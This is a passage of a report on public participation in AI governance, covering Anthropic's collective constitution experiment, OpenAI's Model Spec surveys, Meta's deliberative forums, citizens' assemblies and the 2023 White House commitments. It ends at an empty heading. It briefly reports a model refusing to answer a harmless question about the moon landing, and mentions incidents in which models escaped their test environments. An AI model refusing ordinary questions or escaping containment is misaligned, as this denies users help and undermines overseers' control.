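Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method based on a written set of principles called a "constitution". A model produces two answers to a prompt, a second model picks the one that better fits a given principle, and the first model learns from many such choices which answers to prefer. Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution in use in 2023, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, points out that the public can read and debate principles like these far more easily than the choices of hired raters used in other training methods. People outside the company could also write the principles.

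Anthropic sought public input in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say over technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not let them balance it by race. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in the pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant ideas.

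The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. CIP then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and ideas that this kind of training could not implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

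The researchers chose among the statements using a score designed to stop a majority from outvoting everyone else. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the final cut-off of 0.723. If 99% of the larger group but only half of the smaller one agree, the score is about 0.5 and the statement fails, even though more than 80% of all participants support it.

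*Alignment as Jurisprudence* still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly unfair, given how the score works, but the score protects only groups that the software detects. It does not protect a small minority whose members are spread across both detected groups.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they feared that a constitution of a very different length might not work in training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

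The method favours what people already agree on. A statement putting the common good ahead of individual rights failed because the two groups disagreed, as did one putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles, although public guidance would often be most useful in those conflicts.

### How the test model compared

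The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

The models scored almost the same on general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, especially disability. Huang and colleagues report that the standard model scored better on harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier account of the same experiment, had reported no significant difference. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused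 to answer.

None of these tests measured whether the public model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write constitutions for models, noted that researchers had yet to investigate this. The model also may not have learned all of these principles. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

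CIP called the experiment a success and hoped that developers would build similar processes into their main models. Anthropic did this to a small extent. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. The public's version called for the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

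This is unusually good evidence that a company used public input, since Anthropic named the source of a specific change to how it trained a commercial product. The change probably would not have happened then without the exercise, because the existing constitution discouraged discrimination generally but did not focus on accessibility. However, Anthropic adopted only one principle, on a subject unlikely to require any sacrifice from it, from a document in which about half the ideas were new to the company.

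### The 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the company's reasoning to the model. The disability principle is therefore no longer a separate item with a known public origin. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models as authors and acknowledges Anthropic staff and external reviewers. When Anthropic published the document, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It plans to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. Neither the acknowledgements nor the announcement mentions the 2023 exercise, the thousand Americans who took part in it, or any other public process.

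Anthropic still asks the public for its views. In March 2026 it published the results of interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about what they want from AI and what they fear. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team responsible says on its page, *Societal Impacts*, that it uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour and design new tests. But the participants were all customers, answered separately, and did not propose or vote on rules. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of people Anthropic consulted grew about eightyfold, but the public lost its formal role in writing the constitution.

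### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit parent offered ten grants of $100,000 each for designing democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners' projects included small-group video discussions moderated by AI, and a method for turning people's accounts of their values into guidance for a model. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. When it reported on the programme in January 2024, it announced a new Collective Alignment team to continue the work. It also said that participants' views often changed and that the teams had struggled to recruit people with little internet access.

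OpenAI also worked with CIP that June. The two surveyed 1,000 Americans on priorities such as honesty and harmlessness and used the answers to set the agenda for an online forum, according to a transcript from PDIS, a Taiwanese government unit that works on public participation.

These projects needed a document to change, and OpenAI published one, the Model Spec, in May 2024. It describes how OpenAI's models should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI drew on domain experts for the first version. For the next version, published in February 2025, it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that early findings "directly informed some modifications" but does not identify them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

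OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person saw between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI wrote the prompts and generated the answers, and participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

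To find disagreements, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings may therefore have matched the participants' in some cases where a strict reading of the Spec would not have.

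OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher concluded that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally but did not ask the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

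The news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (LLMBase, 2025) and the consultancy summary *Enterprise AI Analysis* (OwnYourAI, 2025) both describe three of the decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | It could make individual political targeting possible on a large scale |
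| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more work on safeguards |

The adopted wording appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so the link from survey to text is well documented. But the old rule had already allowed general persuasive content. The change fitted what OpenAI already intended, just as most of the Brussels residents' ideas that reached the mobility plan fitted what officials already intended. OpenAI did not change its policy when participants wanted something that the policy ruled out.

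In this case the refusal was probably the safer choice. The October version still forbids tailored persuasion, even when a user gives his age and family circumstances and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant ranking answers to a single prompt had little reason to think of that. Public input can therefore push a company towards fewer restrictions, so a developer that adopted every popular proposal would not necessarily be more cautious.

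The October version also still limited erotica to certain contexts, such as educational or historical ones. That month Sam Altman said ChatGPT would start allowing erotica for verified adults in December, but OpenAI missed that date. The survey gave the company evidence of demand for a product it was already considering.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) credits public feedback in general with many changes since the first version, including feedback from "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company, in which no member of the public has a vote, approves the final text.

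### Meta's community forums

Meta's community forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, involve much more discussion. They use deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a sample of people that resembles the population. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the same survey again. A control group takes both surveys without deliberating, which helps show whether the deliberation caused any change in participants' answers.

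The first large forum, in December 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. They met online, on a Stanford platform that automatically managed the speaking order. After the discussions, participants were more willing than before to let platforms use video recordings to address bullying in members-only spaces.

In October 2023 Meta held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, majorities were willing to let chatbots behave in human-like ways and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. At another forum the next year, people from five countries, including India and Nigeria, discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

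Meta has said that the forums inform its work, but it does not appear to have named any rule or feature of its AI products that it changed because of one. It has developed chatbots with distinct personalities that remember their users, which is consistent with the 2023 results. But participants endorsed a direction that suited the company, so Meta may equally have planned to develop such chatbots anyway.

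By contrast, journalism led to a documented change. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after the reporter asked about them. The forum's participants had discussed how human a chatbot should seem, but they had no access to the company's rules, so they could not have objected to this one.

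Stanford extended the approach in 2025 with a forum on AI agents, with participants from the United States and India. Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal sponsored it at first, and Microsoft and DoorDash joined later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which release many of the most capable models, did not sponsor it. A joint forum makes it harder for one company to choose a question that suits it, but each sponsor can also leave it to the others to respond to the recommendations.

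### Surveys and deliberation

The three companies' programmes differ widely in how much deliberation they involve. In deliberation, people hear one another's reasons and may change their minds, whereas a survey only records what they already think.

| Programme | What participants did | Exchange of reasons | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | Voted on one another's statements | Very little | One principle in Claude's constitution |
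| OpenAI, August 2025 | Ranked answers alone and explained why | None | Clearer wording on political content |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | Discussed briefing material in groups and questioned experts | Extensive | None that Meta has named |

Anthropic describes its exercise as online deliberation. Participants could read and vote on one another's statements and add their own, but they could not ask anyone to defend a view. Huang and colleagues place it between an opinion poll and a citizens' assembly, which seems fair. One supporter, speaking in another PDIS transcript, went further, calling it a "deliberative poll" and saying that the constitution by Anthropic's own researchers "pales in comparison" with the public's. In tests, the models trained on the two constitutions were very similar, though one was somewhat less biased.

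Participants in OpenAI's survey never met, so it was not a convening in the usual sense. The company acknowledges this drawback. People judged erotica, for instance, without having to consider children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI says that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

Meta's programme involved the most deliberation but has the weakest record of uptake. Three cases are too few to show that deliberation reduces influence. More likely, uptake was greater at Anthropic and OpenAI because each had a document of short written rules, and their researchers converted the public's answers into the same form. After reading in a forum report that most people accept human-like chatbots if users know about it, a product team still has to decide what to change.

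### The decisions that companies kept to themselves

All three companies asked the public how a model should behave in conversation, but none asked how much risk of a catastrophe would be acceptable, when a model was safe enough to release, or what should make the company pause. OpenAI's joint survey with CIP came closest, but it had people rank their concerns about AI and did not ask them to set a threshold.

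OpenAI covers these subjects in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, but only the Model Spec went through the collective alignment process. Even within the Spec, OpenAI says that public proposals are less likely to succeed when they would change rules with higher authority. The ban on helping to make biological weapons is among the rules with the highest authority.

On political persuasion, OpenAI consulted the public about how a chatbot should answer, but not about whether to test a model's power to manipulate people before releasing it. In an April 2025 company update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a risk to assess under its framework before release, Fortune reported. It would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. Four months later, it published a survey that covered how a chatbot should respond to political requests.

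The same applies to the speed of development. When OpenAI announced that it was slowing the growth of some of its most advanced training runs, it cited its own research into what future models might be able to do. Anthropic also decided on its own to drop its pause pledge. Even a publicly written constitution might not cover a model's highest-stakes uses. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, notes that Claude's constitution does not govern military deployments, where a contract set the limits on Claude's use.

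Companies have reasons to keep decisions about safety thresholds closed. Test results may contain dangerous information, and few people can judge whether an experiment shows that a model would help someone make a pathogen. But a threshold also depends on how much danger people will accept in return for the benefits, and engineers have no special authority on that. Citizens' panels run by public bodies regularly consider technical subjects after hearing from experts. A company could explain its evidence in general terms and ask a panel what level of risk would justify delaying a model's release.

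### The company's veto

LLMBase observes that OpenAI, not the people it surveyed, has final authority over the Model Spec. The same is true of Anthropic and Meta. The companies also control earlier steps, as when OpenAI selected the prompts and Anthropic and CIP decided which statements counted as relevant. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but criticises Anthropic for not addressing who is in charge of changing it.

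OpenAI argues that a survey of individual preferences cannot reveal every risk. Its reviewers also had to consider whether a permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation, and whether a model could reliably work out what a user intended. The case of tailored persuasion supports this argument, but the argument is less convincing as a reason for OpenAI to be the only judge, since an outside panel could weigh the same risks if OpenAI explained them. OpenAI did at least publish its data and give reasons for its refusals, so critics can dispute particular decisions.

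Anthropic answered some of the same concerns by listing its judgment calls, including several it was unsure about. It also admitted that its researchers might not have been able to train the models without close help from the method's inventors. An independent group could collect principles from the public, but it would therefore still need a developer's cooperation to put them into a leading model.

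Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Claude's 2026 constitution, doubts that exercises like these are the best source of democratic authority. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, he said that "actual democracy is a much better place to look" than a focus group or a set of experts. He wants elected governments to oversee such documents and do much more about AI in general. He added that even full American oversight would not be enough, because the models affect people worldwide who cannot vote in the United States.

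## Citizens' assemblies and panels convened outside the companies

Governments and nonprofits have also convened citizens' panels on AI. Unlike a company, a government can turn a recommendation into a law that binds every developer in its territory. Researchers' counts of how often governments do this in other fields vary widely.

### How often governments adopt citizens' proposals

The most encouraging figures come from the OECD's 2020 survey, *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which collected 289 deliberative processes. For 55 of them, it had information on what the authorities did afterwards. The authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 cases and all of them in 36%. In six cases, they implemented none.

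The OECD's results look far better than those of the climate assemblies Pfeffer studied, most of which had little or no impact. But the OECD lacked implementation data for four-fifths of its cases, and a government that ignored a panel has little reason to track its proposals. Pfeffer also asked whether a recommendation added anything to existing plans, which is a much harder test than whether the government eventually carried it out.

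*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tracked which of 571 proposals survived from participatory processes run by Spanish local governments, including many processes that did not choose participants by lot. Proposals did better if they were cheap, if they fitted existing policy and if they had support inside the town hall. The design of the process also mattered, and proposals from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum, did particularly well. By these criteria, a proposal that a developer should hold back a finished model would start at a disadvantage, because it is expensive and challenges what both the company and its government are doing.

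The French climate convention shows how much counts can differ even for a single panel. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, produced 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron accepted 146 and rejected a tax on large dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. The government later counted more than 100 proposals as wholly or partly carried out or under way. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that only about 10% had been adopted unchanged. Pfeffer's figure of about one in three with any impact lies between the two. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

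These counts differ mainly because the people counting define adoption differently. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a lower-carbon journey took less than four hours, but the resulting law set the limit at two and a half hours. The government could count that as adoption and a member of the convention as a refusal, because the shorter limit left most of the routes in place. A count also gives a minor regulation the same weight as a new tax.

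Jacquet and van der Does (2021), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, distinguish three kinds of consequence. A decision may match what a panel recommended, officials may seriously consider a recommendation whether or not they adopt it, or the panel may change how a government makes future decisions. The Brussels mobility panel did well on the first measure, although officials learned almost nothing from it. A panel can do well on the third even if all its proposals fail, if the government makes such panels permanent.

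### Panels in London and Brussels

Public bodies and nonprofits have run few panels on AI, and most have considered the technology in general rather than the conduct of frontier developers. Taiwan's panel on online fraud is the clearest recent case of a government acting on a deliberation about technology.

| Panel | Participants | Selection | Who had to answer | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
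| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | By lot | Nobody | None in law or company policy |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | By lot | Nobody, though Belgium's government had commissioned it | None in law or company policy |
| Engaged California, 2026 | More than 2,700 | Open questionnaire, then a lottery among volunteers | State agencies, "to the extent practicable" | None yet on frontier safety |
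| Taiwan's online fraud deliberation, 2024 | 447 | Volunteers who replied to random text messages, matched to the population | The ministry that ran it | A law on online advertising |

The nonprofit Connected by Data ran the People's Panel during the week of the Bletchley summit. Its members attended a series of public events in London called the AI Fringe and questioned speakers. They then agreed to recommend a global body for AI that included citizens, a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, help for people whose jobs would change, and openness from everyone involved. The panel could not have influenced the Bletchley declaration, which governments published on the summit's first day, before the panel had finished. No later British policy or company framework appears to credit the panel.

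The panel's eleven members were too few to represent a country's population, and the organisers could not make a minister reply. The panel did show that people with no background in AI could follow the debate and agree on a position within a week, which was probably the most an exercise of its size could do.

Belgium's panel had more authority behind it because the country then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Belgium brought sixty residents together for three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss what part AI should play in Europe. They called for people to stay in control of AI and for better public education. Belgium intended the results to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years.

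The timing was again poor, because negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. The priorities that EU leaders adopted in June 2024 were so general that they could have overlapped with almost any panel's recommendations. The Belgian panel could have informed the EU's code of practice, whose drafting began that autumn, but the published sources for the first draft were laws, company commitments and technical research rather than citizens' recommendations.

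### Engaged California

California's programme is much larger and more closely tied to government. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes it as a form of deliberative democracy modelled on Taiwan's. The state had already tried it on recovery from the Los Angeles fires and on government efficiency. On 7 May 2026 the state invited every resident to describe how AI was affecting work and the economy and to suggest what the government should do.

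The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Small groups then discussed the subject online with facilitators. The state wanted these groups to reflect the workforce, but it drew them by lottery from people who had filled in the questionnaire and asked to take part, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. Such a lottery can balance age or occupation but still leaves out people who never heard of the exercise or did not care enough to sign up. Jeffery Marino, who runs the office, acknowledged to Government Technology that the quality of the findings depends on the state's outreach.

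Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part. Most answered questions on their own, like the people OpenAI surveyed, and only the smaller groups deliberated.

The report came out on 13 October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the most support: making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them. Another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box" and support more peer-reviewed research. The state had asked about jobs, but the leading themes concerned the companies and their technology.

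It also created a mismatch between the findings and the powers of the agencies that had to respond. An executive order of 21 May told state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", but the order is mainly about workers. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Governor of California, 2026) lists severance pay, retraining, employee ownership and early warning of layoffs among the order's subjects. An agency that runs training schemes can use a finding about training, but it has no power to make a frontier developer liable for harm.

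On 18 November, Governor Newsom's administration published proposals that concern frontier developers. They would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, let officials order an emergency shutdown, and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The proposals came only five weeks after the report and fit the public's wish for accountability and safety rules.

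The proposals more likely came from experts and events. The California governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) credits four outside advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, along with the Office of Emergency Services. It also cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Those incidents would have put pressure on the state to act even without Engaged California. The public's report may still help the proposals' supporters in the legislature.

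Engaged California has had a clearer effect on the state's own procedures. In September Newsom signed AB 2103, which gives the programme a permanent legal basis from January 2027. The Assembly approved the final version by 79 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026). Legislative leaders or the secretary of the Government Operations Agency will choose the topics. Outside organisations may give money, but donors cannot choose a topic or take part in the deliberation. Meta, by contrast, paid for its forums and chose their topics.

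The law also requires a yearly report to legislators that records every recommendation, whether the state has implemented those from earlier years, and whether doing so helped with the problem (text in CalMatters' *AB 2103*, 2026). The AI summits never had such a record. Agencies must help with publicity and data, but they do not have to respond to recommendations, and the law places no duty on companies. In most circumstances, the legislature must also provide new money before the programme can take up a topic.

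Online participation platforms commonly attract many people without giving them influence. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam examine earlier efforts in the United States and Singapore. They warn that this can happen when no institution has committed to act.

### Taiwan's deliberation on online fraud

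Taiwan's government had made that commitment. In early 2024 people there were losing money to fraudulent online advertisements, many with faked images of celebrities. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then headed by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask what should be done. It selected 447 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online in March in groups of about ten, on the same Stanford platform that Meta had used.

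The participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability when they failed to deal with fraudulent ones. They also supported slowing the connections of foreign platforms that ignored the rules. In July the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements soon after officials notify them. Platforms that fail to do so can be liable for victims' losses. In 2025 regulators used the law to fine Meta for running advertisements without disclosing who was behind them.

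The law passed within four months of the citizens' deliberation, and the government enforced it against one of the world's largest technology companies. It is less certain that the deliberation caused the law, because the ministry was already preparing legislation when it sent the messages. In 2023 Taiwan had also amended its securities law to make platforms partly responsible for fake investment advertisements. Some further law would very probably have passed anyway. The citizens may have made it stricter or helped it pass sooner, because a platform that lobbied against liability now had to oppose a cross-section of the public as well as a ministry.

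The case shows that a government can use public deliberation to help regulate a company based abroad. It is much weaker evidence that deliberation can change the safety of frontier models. Meta develops such models, but the law applies to it as a seller of advertising. Fraudulent advertisements are visible, their victims complain, and checking an advertiser's identity is a well-understood remedy. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model may be visible only to the developer, and researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities. Taiwan could restrict a model's sale in its own market, but it could not stop a company from training one in California.

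### Landemore's global assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants deliberation to happen at the level at which developers compete. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay she wrote with Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of developers and national governments, and help decide how fast frontier AI should advance. The essay appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman agreed.

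Landemore and Tang's argument begins with two races, one between companies and another between the United States and China. American companies and officials justify the first by pointing to the second. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. All of them would rather share the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only because the others might do so first. Landemore and Tang deny that either race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

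On this view, developers need assurance more than punishment. Suppose seven companies are racing, and each thinks every other is 90% likely to keep to a slower pace. If those chances are independent, the chance that all six others will do so is only 53%. A company would then slow down only if it valued a shared slowdown almost twice as much as racing alone. If verification raised each company's confidence in every other to 99%, the chance would rise to 94%, and a company would need to value a shared slowdown only modestly more than racing alone.

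The proposal therefore combines verification with a witness whom every side can believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Landemore and Tang object that the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. A Chinese developer would have little reason to trust the result, and the Chinese government even less. An assembly that belonged to no company or country might be more credible.

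The stag hunt argument is weakest in its claim that everyone prefers a joint slowdown. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump as rejecting a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this would race even if it were certain its rivals had slowed. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which Downs and colleagues would expect a deep agreement to need penalties. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but the assembly would first have to persuade governments, and its independence gives it no power over them.

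Public opinion alone has not changed developers' safety practices. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could provide information that polls cannot, such as the conditions under which people would accept a faster pace after hearing the arguments. It is less clear why an administration that has dismissed its own voters' opinion would defer to an assembly made up mostly of foreigners.

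An independent assembly would also need permission to operate. Organisers would probably need the Chinese government's cooperation to choose members by lot in China, and other governments might then doubt that those members could speak freely. If the organisers left China out, the assembly could not provide an account that both sides trusted.

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for choosing citizens by lot to help govern AI. In 2024 Landemore urged the World Economic Forum to back a permanent global assembly. Its supporters hoped to launch it at a UN summit that September, but the UN has not created one.

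Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a faster plan with three tiers. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would report to a global one, with the UN as its natural convener.

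This plan relies on the companies in a way that September's proposal was meant to avoid. Landemore asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to provide the first tier because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. She admits that their users do not represent humanity and that models may distort what people tell them. She argues that the later tiers would correct the first, as democracies corrected constitutions that had excluded women. But someone has to organise and pay for those later tiers. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, and she complains that it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

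She compares the resulting constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke, and does not claim that it would be legally binding. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Those penalties could matter, but governments and companies would have to impose them, so the assembly's authority would still depend on the parties it was trying to restrain.

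### The campaign for a citizens' track

A less ambitious campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to include citizens' deliberation in the UN's existing talks. It calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Ugandan Women in AI. Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel, is its interim secretariat.

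The campaign launched a white paper around the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and on 31 July published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. Organisers had been considering the form of such a scheme for at least two years. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed options including a network of local dialogues and a fund to pay existing assemblies to take up AI questions. The fund could support a standing climate assembly, for example, in considering AI's environmental effects, and would avoid the cost of building a new global institution.

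A citizens' track could give countries without a frontier developer a better-informed voice, but it would influence developers' practices very indirectly. Local assemblies would inform a global process, which would inform a Dialogue that has no evident power over companies, and governments would then have to act. The consultation before the Paris summit involved fewer steps and had little visible effect. The track would probably benefit more if even a few governments committed to answering the recommendations in writing than if more assemblies were held.

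### What an assembly could decide

Speed is also a problem for both proposals. The French convention took about nine months. In 2026 Anthropic released two models within a month, and the British institute had been unable to test either one first. No assembly could rule on each release at that pace.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a more practical division of work, in which an assembly would set limits in advance within which officials could respond quickly to an emergency, and would judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. *AI governance*, by the research group DemocracyNext, goes further and treats some delay as a benefit, arguing that deliberation could slow decisions "just enough" to make them legitimate and take account of safety. This defence is reasonable if developers wait for the result, but if they carry on in the meantime, deliberation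 slows only the public's side of the decision.

Convening an assembly too early is also risky. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that judged air pollution important and climate change a distant problem. Governments might have cited that verdict for years. A standing assembly that could revise its conclusions would reduce this risk, and Landemore's later tiers have the same purpose.

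An assembly that set only the acceptable level of risk would need less expertise, but its members would still depend on expert briefings, and current and former employees of developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. Whoever chose the experts could therefore strongly influence the limits. If the assembly were global, the United States and China would both want a say in choosing them.

Members might also spend their time on topics other than catastrophic risk, which the Effective Altruism Forum post predicts will not come up by default in most countries. Engaged California provides some evidence on this, from the place where people are perhaps most likely to have heard of such risk. Participants raised company accountability and safe use without the state asking about either, but the pace of development was not among their three leading themes.

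## Agreements made in closed meetings: the White House and Dumfries House

The heads of frontier developers can carry out whatever they agree among themselves, whereas a citizens' assembly has to persuade a government or a company to act on its advice. A private meeting of executives could therefore change safety practices faster than any other kind of convening. These meetings are also the hardest to study, because outsiders usually see only the final text.

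### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

Wang and colleagues set out to check whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises. The text of those promises rarely specified what would count as keeping them, so the researchers used its wording to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

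| Commitment | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | 3 | Outsiders try to make the model misbehave |
| Share information about risks | 4 | The company shares information with governments |
| Protect model weights | 3 | The company has a programme to detect insider threats |
| Let outsiders report flaws | 2 | The company pays people who find them |
| Help people recognise AI-generated material | 4 | The company marks images its models make |
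| Report publicly on models | 7 | The company publishes its safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 4 | The company takes steps to protect children |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | The company supports training for students and workers |

A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%.

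These figures measure what companies disclosed, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own documents partly for fairness, because each company could then control its own score. But a company could also raise its score by describing what it already did.

The study also has no baseline. It scores each company once, for the end of 2024, and nobody scored the same companies in June 2023, before the pledge, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed what they did. The automated search that supplemented the researchers' reading covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could get a point for something it did before making the pledge. Apple, by contrast, had only five months between signing and the cut-off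 to act on it.

Wang and colleagues recognise the gap and recommend that companies report on each commitment about six months after making it, partly to clarify whether it changed what they would otherwise have done.

One result does hint at influence. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and information about risks. The commitments called for such a forum, and four of the first signatories announced this one within a week of signing. A week is too short to set up such a body from scratch, so either the talks with the White House prompted it or the companies had already planned it.

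### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

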